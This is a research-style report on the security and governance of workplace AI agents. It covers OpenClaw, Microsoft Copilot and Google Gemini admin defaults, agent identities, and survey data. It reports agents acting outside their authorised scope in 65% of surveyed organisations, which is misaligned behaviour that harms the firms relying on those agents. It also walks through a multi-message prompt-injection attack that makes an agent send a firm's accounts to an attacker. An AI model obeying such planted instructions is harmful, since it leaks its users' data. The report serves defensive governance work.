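OpenClaw shows what can happen when an agent spreads without an IT department choosing it. The programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a hobby project called Clawdbot, which was later renamed Moltbot and then OpenClaw. People install the open-source software on their own computers and direct it through chat applications such as WhatsApp or Slack. It usually sends its requests to an outside AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude.

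The agent needed broad access to be useful. IMDA explains that, by default, it can open any file that the person who installed it can open, including the stored keys to that person's other accounts. It may send files and emails to the AI model's provider without the user realising. In a shared Slack channel, it might accept instructions from anyone present.

The agent also remembers what it reads, so an attacker can spread instructions across several messages. In IMDA's example, one message tells the agent to gather all relevant data in one place whenever it prepares a financial report. Another tells it to copy any data gathered this way to an outside backup. Each message looks reasonable on its own, but the next time the agent prepares a report, it sends the firm's accounts to the attacker.

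Users extended OpenClaw with "skills", add-ons from a public marketplace. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills there on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. By late April, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, over 100 of them rated high. That count partly reflects OpenClaw's popularity, because popular software attracts more people looking for flaws. *ASTELD* (2026) argues that fixing individual bugs can't solve the underlying problem, which is a design that includes an unvetted marketplace and stores passwords and keys as plain text.

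OpenClaw has some safeguards on by default. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, a normal installation accepts connections only from the same computer, most chat channels reply to an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message, and the agent responds only in approved groups. But sandboxing, which confines an agent to a sealed-off part of the computer, is off by default, and the agent runs commands without asking, according to *The trust boundary*. The developers say they chose this deliberately for a single trusted user, and the documentation says it is not "a vulnerability by itself".

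These defaults keep strangers from giving the agent orders directly, but they offer much less protection against prompt injection, which arrives in material the trusted user has asked the agent to read.

Employers quickly moved to restrict the agent. In January 2026 Jason Grad, who runs a technology start-up, warned his 20 employees to keep it off company computers and away from work accounts, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. A Meta executive told his team that they could lose their jobs for running it on their usual work laptops. CloudOne Digital's *Company-Wide Security Alert* banned it from all company-managed devices and systems.

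Microsoft advised in February that OpenClaw was "not appropriate to run on a standard personal or enterprise workstation". It said firms that wanted to try it should use a separate machine, separate accounts and non-sensitive data. Microsoft sells a rival agent and recommended its own security products, but IMDA, a Singapore government agency, gave much the same advice about separate machines and accounts. IMDA advised against using the open-source version for critical work but explained how to experiment with it more safely.

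The bans lasted. Lin (2026) wrote in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, a September 2026 post on the project's own blog, that most organisations' IT departments ban such agents by default. Lin gave no figures and was announcing a version designed to overcome the objection, but the admission is telling because the project wants organisations to adopt it.

Better safeguards arrived late. OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, had stronger sandboxing, role-based permissions, approval controls and auditing. In *OpenClaw 2.0 is here*, Franzen (2026) judged that it increasingly answered the security concerns, "but not necessarily by default", and noted that public interest had peaked in March. The improvements came about nine months after OpenClaw's original launch and five months after that peak. The enterprise version that Lin announced was still suitable only for internal trials. Rejection by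 employers seems to have pushed the developers towards safer products, since Lin gave employers' demand for better security and governance as the reason for building the enterprise version.

The OpenClaw episode supports the argument that bundling removes a natural point for review. Because OpenClaw was a separate tool, Grad could decide whether to allow it before his staff depended on it. In the exposure formula, a successful ban reduces the number of agents rather than raising safeguard coverage.

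It is unknown how well the bans worked, because there seem to be no published counts of OpenClaw on company computers before and after a ban. Microsoft gave administrators search queries for finding programs named "openclaw", "moltbot" or "clawdbot", but an employee could evade these searches by renaming the program. OpenClaw is also an extreme case, since a firm that buys a standalone agent designed for businesses may get much stronger protection. OpenClaw is therefore better evidence about what employees install for themselves than about standalone agents in general.

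### Does a bundled agent draw staff away from unapproved tools?

An employee who already has a decent agent in her email program has less reason to install OpenClaw. If enough people reason that way, bundling could reduce total harm even if the suite's safeguards are mediocre, because a partly protected agent would replace an unprotected one. This is plausible, and the history of file sharing gives it some support, but no study seems to have compared the use of unapproved tools before and after a bundled agent arrived.

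The available surveys show that employees often use personal AI tools even when their employer provides one. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries and reported that 88% of those with AI from their employer also used personal AI tools for work. The substitution claim could still be true, because an employee who used ChatGPT every day before her firm bought Copilot, and once a month afterwards, would still be among the 88%. Gartner also didn't separate bundled tools from others that employers provide.

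The Resume Now survey offers similar evidence. In it, 76% of workers used personal tools, and 41% said their employer had given them no AI tools, training or guidance. Even if everyone in that 41% used personal tools, at least 59% of the remaining workers must have used them too. Some of those remaining workers may have received only guidance, though, and so had no official tool to switch to.

Employees may have good reasons to use personal tools alongside the company's. Gartner found that people who used both were 1.7 times as likely to report saving significant time as people who used only company tools. The extra tools may not explain the difference, because enthusiasts probably try more tools and also get more out of each one. Still, the MIT study reported by Fortune found that personal tools often gave better returns than official projects.

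A weak bundled agent might increase the use of unapproved agents. Someone who has never used an agent might try the one in Word, like the idea, run into its limits and look for something more capable. Most Microsoft 365 users have the basic version of Copilot or none at all, so many people could be in that position. There is no direct evidence for this either, but even a weak effect could matter, because at most firms the people who don't yet use an unapproved agent probably outnumber those who do.

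Suppose that 300 of a firm's 1,000 employees use unapproved agents when a bundled one becomes available. If 30% of those 300 switch to the bundled agent, 90 people stop using unapproved ones. If 15% of the other 700 try the bundled agent and then move on to an unapproved one, 105 people start. The number of unapproved users rises from 300 to 315, even though existing users were twice as likely to stop as the others were to start. These figures are invented, and a better bundled agent could easily reverse the result.

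Regional differences in defaults could help settle the question. The Copilot app isn't installed automatically in the European Economic Area, so a multinational company could compare how often staff in each region connected to outside AI services before and after the app appeared elsewhere. It would also have to count use on personal phones, because an employee who moved her unapproved agent from a work laptop to her own phone would otherwise seem to have stopped using it.

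Even if staff switched completely from separate tools to the agent bundled with their work suite, that wouldn't guarantee oversight. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) lists AI features embedded in business platforms, alongside consumer tools and personal accounts, among the ways staff use AI with little visibility to their employer. So if an administrator doesn't know that a suite's agent is on, an employee who switches to it has moved from one kind of shadow AI to another.

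## What do today's suites switch on, and what can administrators control?

By late 2026, Microsoft and Google had turned most of their AI features on by default and given administrators many ways to turn them off. Some of these controls do less than their names suggest. For example, turning off "agents" in Microsoft 365 leaves two of Microsoft's own agents running.

During 2026, Microsoft's documents began to call Microsoft 365 Copilot "Microsoft Copilot". The title of Microsoft's introduction to agents now uses the new name, but the page's web address still contains the old one. An administrator following an older guide may have to look for a setting under the new name.

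The defaults below come mainly from the vendors' instructions to administrators. Some of those date from the spring or summer of 2026, and the vendors revise them often.

| Feature | Capability default | Who can change it | What remains on afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in Copilot | On for all users | An administrator, for everyone or for chosen groups | Researcher and Analyst, for people with a paid licence |
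| Researcher, Analyst and Planner agents | On for everyone with a paid licence | An administrator, but only by blocking them for everyone | Copilot's ordinary chat |
| Copilot chat that draws on work data | On with a paid licence | An administrator, through the user's licence | Chat based mainly on the web, and Copilot in Office programs and Teams |
| Uploading agents that can take actions | Open to all users | An administrator, for everyone or for chosen groups | Uploads of simpler agents |
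| Claude models in Copilot | On in most commercial tenants; due to go on in the EU, EFTA and UK on 9 December 2026 | An administrator, for everyone or for chosen groups | Copilot, using other models |
| Advanced Claude models whose data Anthropic keeps | Off everywhere | An administrator | Not applicable |
| Gemini in Workspace programs | On | An administrator, program by program in some editions | Gemini in other programs, which can still read the first program's data |
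| Gemini Enterprise agents | Allowed, and able to request any Workspace data | An administrator | Agents on an approved list, and features that aren't agents |

### How an administrator controls Microsoft's agents

The agent registry in the Microsoft 365 admin center, the website where customers manage the suite, lists a tenant's agents. It shows each agent's capabilities, data sources and custom actions, so an administrator can check what an agent uses without asking whoever built it. Microsoft says the administrator can also use the list to install an agent for users, block it for everyone, delete it along with its files, or give it a new owner.

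This is an advantage over standalone agents, which a firm has to find before it can list them. Microsoft also sells Agent 365, a system for managing agents from Microsoft and other companies. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in it since its launch in May. Simform, a consultancy that helps businesses build agents, reports that the count had reached nearly 40 million two months after the launch. Many of those early registrations were probably for agents that already existed. Some registered agents may also be unused, so these figures are a better measure of the size of the inventory than of how much work agents do.

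Administrators manage individual agents in the registry and use broader settings to control who can use agents and which types are allowed. Microsoft gives all users access by default, but administrators can limit it to chosen groups or remove it for everyone. They can also disallow agents from Microsoft, from their own organisation or from outside publishers. Disallowed agents disappear from the employees' agent store, except for Microsoft's own, which employees can still see but can't install.

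Two further rules apply changes in bulk. One installs chosen Microsoft agents for every user, which mostly increases the number of agents. The other finds agents whose creator has left the firm and assigns them to that person's manager, which improves the inventory.

Employees can also build agents themselves. Microsoft requires an administrator's approval before an employee can publish an agent to the whole organisation, but not before an employee shares one with colleagues. The administrator can see the shared agent in the registry and block it, though colleagues may already be using it by then.

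Microsoft has added limits on agent sharing in stages. In October 2025 it began letting administrators decide who could create links that share an agent with the whole organisation, but the existing behaviour continued unless they changed it. Collab365's *Microsoft gives tenant admins control over who can receive Copilot agents* describes a sharing policy, documented in May 2026, that applies to every new agent made with Agent Builder, Microsoft's simple tool for employees. According to Microsoft's instructions, employees can still share an agent directly with named people under the strictest option, although Collab365 calls it a block on all sharing.

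When an employee shares an agent with specific people, those people also automatically get access to the SharePoint files tied to it, according to Collab365. An employee who only meant to share a useful tool could therefore add to the firm's oversharing of files.

Uploads follow a similar pattern. Employees can upload agents that they or a developer built elsewhere, and since 25 September 2026 administrators have been able to restrict who uploads the more powerful ones. Asböck (2026), in *Restrict who can upload advanced agents and plugins to Microsoft 365 Copilot*, defines these as agents with actions or an MCP server. The restriction doesn't cover agents that contain only instructions. Administrators had a month to choose a setting, and if they didn't, uploads stayed open to all users.

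In both cases Microsoft added a control whose default setting permits what employees were already doing. This default avoids disrupting anyone's work, but protection starts only when an administrator changes it. Counting the available controls would therefore overstate the safeguards in force.

Microsoft went further with agent blueprints, the templates its sign-in service, Entra, uses to create accounts for agents. The default gives employees a new power rather than preserving one they already had. Topedia Blog's *Control who can create agent blueprints in Microsoft Entra* (2026) reports that from November 2026 ordinary users can create blueprints unless an administrator stops them. Redmond's *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints* (2026) also reports that the permission is on by default.

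Administrators have their own agent, which can carry out tasks in the admin center. Microsoft preinstalls it for people with administrator roles. The agent must ask for confirmation before every change, and the usual logs record what it does. Both the agent and these safeguards are on by default. Caution is an obvious choice here because the agent can alter a whole tenant's settings, and its users are the customers most likely to notice a mistake.

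Administrators can also turn off or limit Copilot's chat. Asböck (2026), in *Disabling Copilot Chat and Work IQ Chat*, describes two ways that Microsoft had made available by September 2026. Administrators can restrict the Copilot app to certain users, which removes Copilot Chat from the app and from Outlook for everyone else. When Asböck tried this, some error messages appeared where Microsoft seemed to have forgotten that Copilot was built in. Administrators can instead remove one part of a paid licence, so that chat relies mainly on the web, while Copilot still works in Office programs and can still summarise Teams meetings. Asböck called this "a curious configuration" because the user then looks like a basic user in one program and a paying user in the rest.

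### Why Researcher and Analyst stay on

Microsoft's Researcher and Analyst agents used to follow the same access setting as other agents. Microsoft began removing them from that setting on 15 December 2025. An administrator can now choose "No users" in the agent settings while leaving both available to everyone with a paid Copilot licence. Microsoft said the change reflected customer feedback and kept people from losing basic tools.

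After an administrator turns agents off, Researcher and Analyst disappear from Copilot's side menu and employees can't call them up by typing their names, but both remain in a separate "Tools" menu. An administrator who checked only the side menu would think the setting had removed both agents.

Topedia Blog's *Microsoft-installed Core Agents in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft has since extended this treatment to its Planner agent, making it the third of the "core agents", which Microsoft installs and manages itself. Administrators can block a core agent for everyone but can't limit it to some employees. Microsoft's support staff told the blog that the company decides at release which agents are core. Two other Microsoft agents, for learning and surveys, had also reached general release without becoming core, so customers can't easily predict which agents their general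 setting won't cover.

Microsoft justifies the exemption by saying that Researcher and Analyst are part of Copilot's chat and carry the same security and privacy commitments as the rest of the suite. Those commitments address worries about where data goes, but they don't help a firm that turned agents off because of oversharing, since Researcher can use work files as a source. Researcher also has a "Computer Use" mode in which it operates a virtual computer. Administrators can limit the websites it visits there and turn off work data as a source.

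### Claude in Copilot, region by region

Microsoft's default for Anthropic's models has varied by region and over time. Microsoft made Anthropic a subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data under Microsoft's contracts and oversight. It added a switch for Anthropic's models to the admin center on 8 December 2025 and turned the models on in most commercial tenants on 7 January 2026. The switch was initially off by default in the EU, the EFTA countries and the UK, and government tenants didn't get one.

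Microsoft kept Anthropic's models off in Europe at a time when it processed their data outside the EU Data Boundary, its commitment to store and process European customers' data within the EU and EFTA. Within months, a separate setting allowed the models there in Excel and PowerPoint, starting on 4 May 2026, according to itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*. The setting was on by default unless certain exceptions applied, and Microsoft still processed the data outside the boundary.

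On 5 November, Lamanna (2026), the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot, announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that Microsoft would move the processing inside the boundary by the end of the year. The announcement still described the main setting as off by default in the EU and EFTA. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that Microsoft would turn on the models there on 9 December unless an administrator had disabled them.

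The default changes on the same date in the UK. Constantin (2026), in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*, cites a report in The Register that Anthropic will process British customers' data in the United States. ChangePilot adds that Microsoft hasn't announced any commitment to process it in the UK. In the EU, by contrast, Microsoft is due to remove the main objection to the models as it turns them on.

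What happens on 9 December depends on the tenant's existing setting:

- If nobody has made a choice, all users get the models.
- If an administrator has chosen all users, no users or specific groups, that choice stands.
- If the tenant allowed the models only in Office programs such as Excel, all users get them throughout Copilot, because Microsoft is retiring the narrower option.

The last case matters most for safety practice because an administrator who reviewed the models and chose the cautious middle option will get the broadest one unless she changes the setting. She can still turn the models off after 9 December, but she first has to notice that her earlier choice no longer applies.

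The regional difference may be a natural experiment. For about 11 months, similar firms on either side of the Atlantic had different defaults for the same models, although the May change complicates the comparison. The first weeks after 9 December could be a second experiment if Microsoft published how many European tenants turned the models off before and after the deadline.

### Gemini's overlapping switches

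Gemini is on by default across Workspace. In some editions, administrators can turn it off for a department or a custom group. A group's setting overrides a department's, so an employee whose department has Gemini turned off can still have it through a group.

People also need Google's "smart features" to be on before they can use Gemini in these programs. Gmail's smart features were off by default in Europe and Japan, so employees there may not get Gemini until someone turns those features on, even though Gemini's own setting is on by default.

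Gemini in Gmail can still read Drive files after an administrator turns Gemini off in Drive, because the switch controls only where people can use Gemini. Administrators could easily assume from its name that it also controls what Gemini can read.

In April 2026, Google gave administrators control over which sources Gemini can search. Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026) describes a system that lets Gemini search an employee's mail, chats, calendar and files for background to a request. Administrators can turn off each source. If they turn off Drive, Gemini stops searching it but still reads any file the employee specifically mentions. Google recommends leaving every source on for the best results.

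This barrier keeps Gemini from coming across an overshared salary spreadsheet by accident, but Gemini will still open it for someone who already knows about it and asks for it.

Gemini Enterprise, Google's separate platform for business agents, has its own settings. A firm needs a licence for it, and employees can use it only if the service is on, according to Google (2026). Once it is on, by default, Workspace users can use its agents, and the agents can request access to any Workspace data, though a request isn't the same as access.

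Administrators can turn off either the agents or Gemini Enterprise's access to Workspace data. If they turn off the agents, other Gemini Enterprise features can still read Workspace data. If they turn off data access, employees can still use the agents, but the agents can't reach anything in Workspace.

A firm can also block all agents and then allow selected ones through a "management list", whose settings override the general rule. This restores something close to the security review a firm would carry out before buying a standalone agent. The firm has to choose this arrangement, because Google allows all agents by default.

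### What stays off until somebody asks for it

Both vendors leave some features off by default. Microsoft leaves several off, and these tend to be experimental or to send data outside its usual contracts. *Copilot Admin Toggles*, a guide to the settings for financial firms, lists the defaults as of April 2026. Copilot Tuning, a test feature for adapting Copilot to a firm's own material, was off and available only to tenants with at least 5,000 Copilot licences. Models from Elon Musk's xAI were also off, because xAI handles the data under its own terms instead of Microsoft's.

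Anthropic's most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, are also off by default in every region, including those where other Claude models are on, because Anthropic itself keeps the data. According to Constantin, it usually does so for up to 30 days. An administrator has to opt in to these models separately.

Microsoft's main test therefore seems to be whether it can offer its standard promises about data. That makes sense for privacy, but it doesn't measure what an agent might do. Researcher passes the test and stays on, even though it can operate a computer.

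Some protective features in the same list were off. For instance, alerts about spending on usage-based features were not sent until an administrator set them up. Without them, an agent stuck in a loop could run up a large bill before anyone at the firm noticed.

A feature can also be visible to users while it is switched off. From the end of January 2027, Microsoft plans to show Cowork and other usage-billed tools to all licensed Copilot users, though administrators can delay this by a month. The tools will still need administrators' approval, but administrators may face much more pressure to give it. ChangePilot advises them to decide how to handle requests for access before the tools appear.

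### An identity for every new agent

Each new agent that a firm builds with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building more capable agents, now receives its own identity in Entra. The firm can't opt out of this safeguard.

Microsoft quickly changed agent identities from an option to a requirement. An early version of Microsoft's *Automatically create Entra agent identities for Copilot Studio agents (preview)* described a test feature that administrators had to turn on. Microsoft says it began creating identities for all new agents on 18 March 2026. In June it still offered what it called a temporary opt-out. Simform says the opt-out ended in July, and KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reported on 30 November that there was still no way to decline.

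Simform dates the first automatic identities to May instead of March. Either way, the safeguard became compulsory within about four months, while MFA took six years to go from a free option to a requirement for cloud administrators. Employees don't have to do anything for an agent to have an identity, which probably explains much of the difference.

According to Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*, the identity gives the agent a record in Entra, where administrators can monitor its sign-ins and see which connectors it may use to reach services such as a calendar or mailbox. Nobody at the customer's firm, including its administrators, can create credentials to impersonate the agent. An attacker who obtained the agent's identity couldn't use it to call Outlook directly, because Microsoft's connector system checks every request against the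 firm's policies.

Security improved less than that list suggests. Previously, some administrators could create credentials for an agent's account, but those credentials gave no access to customer data. Microsoft describes the enhancement as "governance visibility" and says agents sign in the same way as before.

The identity also has several gaps:

- **Where the agent runs.** Firms can write Conditional Access rules for agents, for example to allow sign-ins only from certain networks, if they have the necessary licences. Microsoft enforces those rules only when the agent runs in Teams. An agent on the firm's website connects by an older route that the rules don't cover.
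- **What the agent connects to.** The list of permissions leaves out custom connectors, MCP servers and some other tools. An administrator who relies on it could miss an agent's least familiar connections.
- **How much a permission allows.** If the builder adds a whole connector instead of selected actions, the agent may carry out anything the connector offers.
- **Which agents have one.** Agents made with Agent Builder don't receive an identity, and older Copilot Studio agents keep their previous accounts until Microsoft moves them.

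The final gap can greatly reduce coverage. Suppose a firm has 20 new Copilot Studio agents, 30 older ones and 150 from Agent Builder. Only the 20 new Copilot Studio agents have an identity, which is 10% of the firm's agents.

An agent's identity also doesn't show whether its instructions are legitimate. If a prompt injection causes an agent to email a file through a connector it is allowed to use, the request comes from the right agent with the right permission, so the identity alone won't stop the email. The log may help the firm work out what happened.

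Each identity names a sponsor, the person responsible for the agent, normally its builder. Microsoft automates this record, but the firm has to keep it accurate. Simform points out that the role passes to the sponsor's manager only if an administrator has set up a process for it. Otherwise, when a sponsor leaves the firm, the agent will keep running under their name.

Microsoft warns that existing agents may fail if a firm disables the identities across its tenant. A tenant can also hold only a limited number of records. A firm that reaches the limit can't create another Copilot Studio agent, because Microsoft won't create the agent without an identity.

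### Keeping agents out of the finance folder

Suppose a firm of 200 people keeps its accounts in a shared folder. Its eight finance staff use the folder every day, and the administrator doesn't want any agent to read it.

She should start with ordinary file permissions in either suite. Copilot and Gemini work with files that the signed-in employee can already open, so removing access for the 192 people who don't need the accounts stops them from reaching those files through an assistant. The other eight are harder to deal with because they need the files, and their assistants can read any file they can open.

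In Microsoft 365, she would then need to do the following:

1. Restrict agents to a group that leaves out the finance team.
2. Block Researcher, Analyst and Planner in the registry, since the first step may not remove them. This takes them away from all 200 employees, because she can't block a core agent for only eight.
3. Remove the finance team's access to the Copilot app, and turn off Copilot in Word and Excel for them as well. According to *Copilot Admin Toggles*, the mode that edits documents is on even for people without a paid licence.
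4. Search the registry for agents that already use the folder, and block them.
5. Tell the finance team not to share agents built on the folder, because sharing one could give a colleague access to the files behind it.

She might prefer to protect the files without changing the team's tools. She could move the folder to its own SharePoint site and keep Copilot from searching that site. *Copilot Admin Toggles* names Restricted SharePoint Search as the setting that controls what Copilot's search draws on. But a limit on searching may not cover a file that an employee opens and asks about. She could also label the files as confidential and write a rule to keep Copilot out of them, but this works only if somebody labels each new file. For old accounts that nobody needs, Microsoft's archive is simpler, since Copilot can't read archived files.

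In Google Workspace, the steps would be different:

1. Put the finance team in its own department and turn Gemini off in every Workspace program. If she leaves it on in Gmail, the team can still use it to read files in Drive.
2. Check that no group setting turns Gemini back on for any of the eight.
3. Turn off the separate Gemini app for the team.
4. If the firm has Gemini Enterprise, turn off its access to Workspace data. Blocking only the agents would leave its other features able to read the accounts.

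The cheaper business editions lack the switches for individual programs. A firm on one of them could turn off Drive as a source for Workspace Intelligence, but Gemini would still read any finance file that an employee named. The firm could also turn off smart features for the team, but Google lets users control those features too, so the administrator would need to check that employees couldn't turn them back on.

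Neither set of steps controls an agent running on a team member's laptop, and that agent could read any finance files stored there. A standalone cloud agent couldn't read the folder until someone connected it to the suite, so for this one folder, the firm would be safer by default with that kind of agent.

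## What have organisations done once agents arrived in their suite?

Copilot gave many organisations an urgent reason to check who could open their files, and most of them did at least part of that work. Many also held back their agents in the meantime. But the best evidence covers firms that chose to buy Copilot, so it shows less about firms that received an agent in a routine update.

### Copilot and years of careless sharing

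Copilot works with the employee's permissions, as Microsoft tells administrators, so its arrival made oversharing a pressing problem. Tony Redmond recalled in a September 2026 review for Office 365 for IT Pros that customers were unprepared when Microsoft announced Copilot in March 2023. They had years of abandoned files and sites, and hardly anyone managed permissions.

*Why Microsoft 365 AI Demands More Than Good Intentions* (Buckley, 2026) describes an earlier panic of the same kind, when Microsoft launched Delve, a tool that showed employees documents from around their organisation. Customers insisted that their permissions were broken, but Delve was applying the permissions they had set. If tenants were still in the state Tony Redmond describes in 2023, the Delve scare can't have led to a lasting clean-up of permissions in most of them.

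Oversharing lasts partly because no one has all the information needed to fix it. Suppose a personnel department shares a folder with the whole firm so that staff can download a holiday form, and someone later saves the pay review there. The IT administrator can see that everyone has access, but not that one of the files is confidential. The personnel department knows the file is confidential but has no reason to look at the sharing settings.

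### The tools that came later

Microsoft has added many protections since launching Copilot, some of them about three years after announcing it. Microsoft (2025) set late March 2026 as the start of general release for rules that keep Copilot from using sensitive data typed into a prompt. In April and May, the company extended another rule that keeps Copilot out of files with certain labels, so that it covers Office files wherever they are stored. Customers had asked for this change, according to Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*.

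A third rule stops Copilot from processing external email, an obvious route for prompt injection. Customers could try it from June 2026, but Microsoft (2026) has postponed the general release from July 2026 to January 2027.

Copilot's arrival prompted the vendor to do safety work, but only after a long delay, and administrators still have to write these rules for their own tenants.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step* (2026) recommends starting with tight limits and relaxing them later. The administrator first gives Copilot licences to a few people and lists the sites that hold confidential files. She then turns on Restricted Content Discovery for those sites, and any she is unsure about, to keep Copilot from finding what is in them. Labels and data-loss rules protect individual files elsewhere. She can open a site to Copilot once somebody shows a business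 need for it.

Restricting which sites Copilot can see makes it much less useful if most of the firm's work is hidden. The people who run a site can also turn the restriction off, so the administrator has to persuade them to ask first.

EPC Group's *SharePoint Oversharing Remediation Before Copilot* reports that Microsoft is retiring Restricted SharePoint Search and has blocked new activations since 31 July 2026. A firm that wants to keep Copilot away from its finance site would now use Restricted Content Discovery.

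### Did Copilot prompt the clean-up?

The most relevant survey comes from ShareGate, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365. It covered 851 IT leaders in seven countries, mostly at medium-sized and large organisations, and 93% had deployed Copilot at least partly. To prepare for AI, 86% had cleaned up their content, 51% across the whole organisation and 35% only in certain departments.

ShareGate's article describes the 51% as having cleaned up before deploying AI, but its press release, *Nearly 1 in 3 Organizations Report AI-Driven Data Exposure Incidents* (2026), describes them as having completed a governance review "since enabling" the tools. If the article is right, the prospect of Copilot prompted the work and files were safer by the time it arrived, whereas the press release implies that Copilot was already searching those files before organisations had finished checking them.

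In the survey, 29% of organisations said AI tools had revealed sensitive internal data that they shouldn't have had access to, and another 8% didn't know whether this had happened. Customer records were the most common kind of data revealed.

ShareGate says the organisations that avoided exposure were those that dealt with their permissions first, but it gives no incident rates to support this. The totals don't show whether it is true, because the 49% that hadn't completed an organisation-wide clean-up could account for all of the exposures or only some. Only 14% had done no clean-up, so at least 15% of organisations had both an exposure and some clean-up, though some of them may have cleaned up because of the exposure.

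Delays are further evidence that organisations took the risks seriously. AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 750 people responsible for data or AI at their organisations. Of these, 86% had delayed deploying agents because of concerns about data security or data management, by an average of 5.92 months. Almost all (95.5%) had also acted on security concerns about agents in the past year. The most common measure was adding human approval, followed by training staff. AvePoint sells data governance software, so it has an interest in showing that poor data management holds up AI.

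The research firm Ponemon also found that worries about risk were delaying the adoption of agents. In its survey, published in March 2026, 43% of respondents said their organisation lacked proper controls for agents, according to ASIS International's *5 Survey Takeaways About Agentic AI Risk Management*.

Buying Copilot licences gives a firm a chance to review the agent that a routine update doesn't, and an administrator can assign a few licences while she checks permissions. Much of the evidence on clean-ups and delays therefore concerns agents that are built into the suite but still require a purchase. None of these surveys measured how firms responded to a feature that was turned on automatically for every user.

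Safety practices can also come first and make organisations more likely to adopt agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA and Google Cloud Study Finds Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor* (2025) reports that organisations with comprehensive AI policies were nearly twice as likely to be early adopters of agents. If careful firms adopt agents sooner, firms with agents will tend to have better safeguards even where the agents changed nothing. Surveying the same firms before and after an agent arrived could separate the two explanations, but no such survey seems to exist.

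### What broader surveys of agents found

The research firm EMA surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents. According to Cequence's *Your Agents Have Access. But Do You Have Control?* (2026), all worked at organisations in North America, Europe, the Middle East or Africa that had at least 1,000 employees and were deploying or evaluating agents.

The survey's best-known result, reported by TechInformed, is that 65% of respondents had seen an agent act outside its "intended scope or authorized access". That wording could cover anything from opening the wrong folder to changing a live system. Of all respondents, 29% reported a measurable impact and 36% caught the problem before it did material harm. Even if the sample were random, the true figure for the combined 65% could plausibly lie between about 58% and 72%.

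The results on safeguards are more useful here, because they correspond to several of the practices that limit harm from agents. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, gives these figures:

| Practice | What the organisations reported |
|---|---|
| Inventory | 47% lacked a reliable one |
| Agent identity | 54.5% required a unique identity for every agent and enforced the rule |
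| Limited permissions | 32.7% gave agents only the access they needed |
| Logging | Just over 46% couldn't easily produce a full record of one agent's last 30 days |
| Incident response | 32.2% could detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes |

These figures count organisations, so they don't measure the share of agents that have safeguards. An organisation with 50 well-controlled agents and one it has forgotten might truthfully say it has no reliable inventory. The survey also shows that confidence is a poor guide to safety. Only 32.7% limited agents to the access they needed, but 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents didn't have too much access.

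Vanson Bourne, another research firm, surveyed a much larger group of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Of these, 87% thought their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). Her article quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a consultancy that specialises in Microsoft products, which suggests that Avanade paid for the survey.

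More than half of these managers said their teams' AI could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval. They were reporting their beliefs about systems that other people may run. The survey also covered five kinds of AI, including predictive analytics and older process automation, so their answers aren't only about agents.

Two other surveys found that organisations struggle to tell what agents have done. In a survey of 2,800 security executives and practitioners by Palo Alto Networks, a security company, two in five organisations couldn't reconstruct an agent's actions, and 53% logged those actions under a developer's identity or access token (Riley, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*). Those agents help to write and release software, and few are likely to come with an office suite. A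 survey of 228 IT and security professionals found that over two thirds of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's (Cloud Security Alliance, *More Than Two Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent*). The identity company Aembit paid for that survey and helped to write it.

None of these surveys reports separate results for bundled and standalone agents. EMA's results group agents by the work they do, with IT help desks the most common at 56.4%, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*. Vanson Bourne's category of "standalone generative tools" covers tools that write text or code, regardless of how the company got them.

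The surveys don't separate bundled agents from standalone ones, so they can't show which route leads to better safeguards. Suppose half the organisations EMA surveyed relied on bundled agents and half on standalone ones. An overall rate of 33% for limited permissions could mean 50% in the first group and 16% in the second, or the reverse. Many large organisations also have both kinds, so one answer may cover both. And each survey covers a single point in time, so it can't show how long organisations took to add safeguards after an agent arrived.

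### Why 35 deployments all scored in the lowest band

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) scored 35 agent deployments that companies had described publicly. It relied on case studies, engineering blogs, conference talks and job advertisements instead of managers' survey answers. All 35 deployments fell in the lowest of five bands.

Each deployment received four scores between 0 and 1, for its control of individual agents, its control of groups of interacting agents, its human supervision, and its day-to-day operation of agents at scale. The overall score gives extra weight to the weakest area:

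overall score = 0.6 × lowest score + 0.4 × average score.

A deployment needs an overall score of 0.25 to leave the lowest band. Of the 35 deployments, 28 scored 0.25 in three areas and zero for interacting agents, which gives an overall score of 0.075. With a zero in that area, a deployment would have to average about 0.83 in the other three to reach the next band. The missing practice for interacting agents therefore largely explains why they all fell in the lowest band.

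Telukunta and colleagues also scored missing evidence as missing capability. A bank that logs everything its agents do, but has never publicly described this, would get no credit for its logs. Companies have good reasons to keep security arrangements private, so this rule lowers their scores, in the direction that Telukunta and colleagues had predicted. They accept that the scores are lower bounds.

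They argue, however, that secrecy probably doesn't explain the zeros for interacting agents, because none of the 22 agent-management tools they examined fully covered this area and only three partly did. That is a reasonable argument, though a firm with a single agent would have little need for such a tool. The study is better evidence of how little companies disclose than of how well they protect themselves, and it doesn't compare bundled with standalone agents.

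### Large firms and small ones

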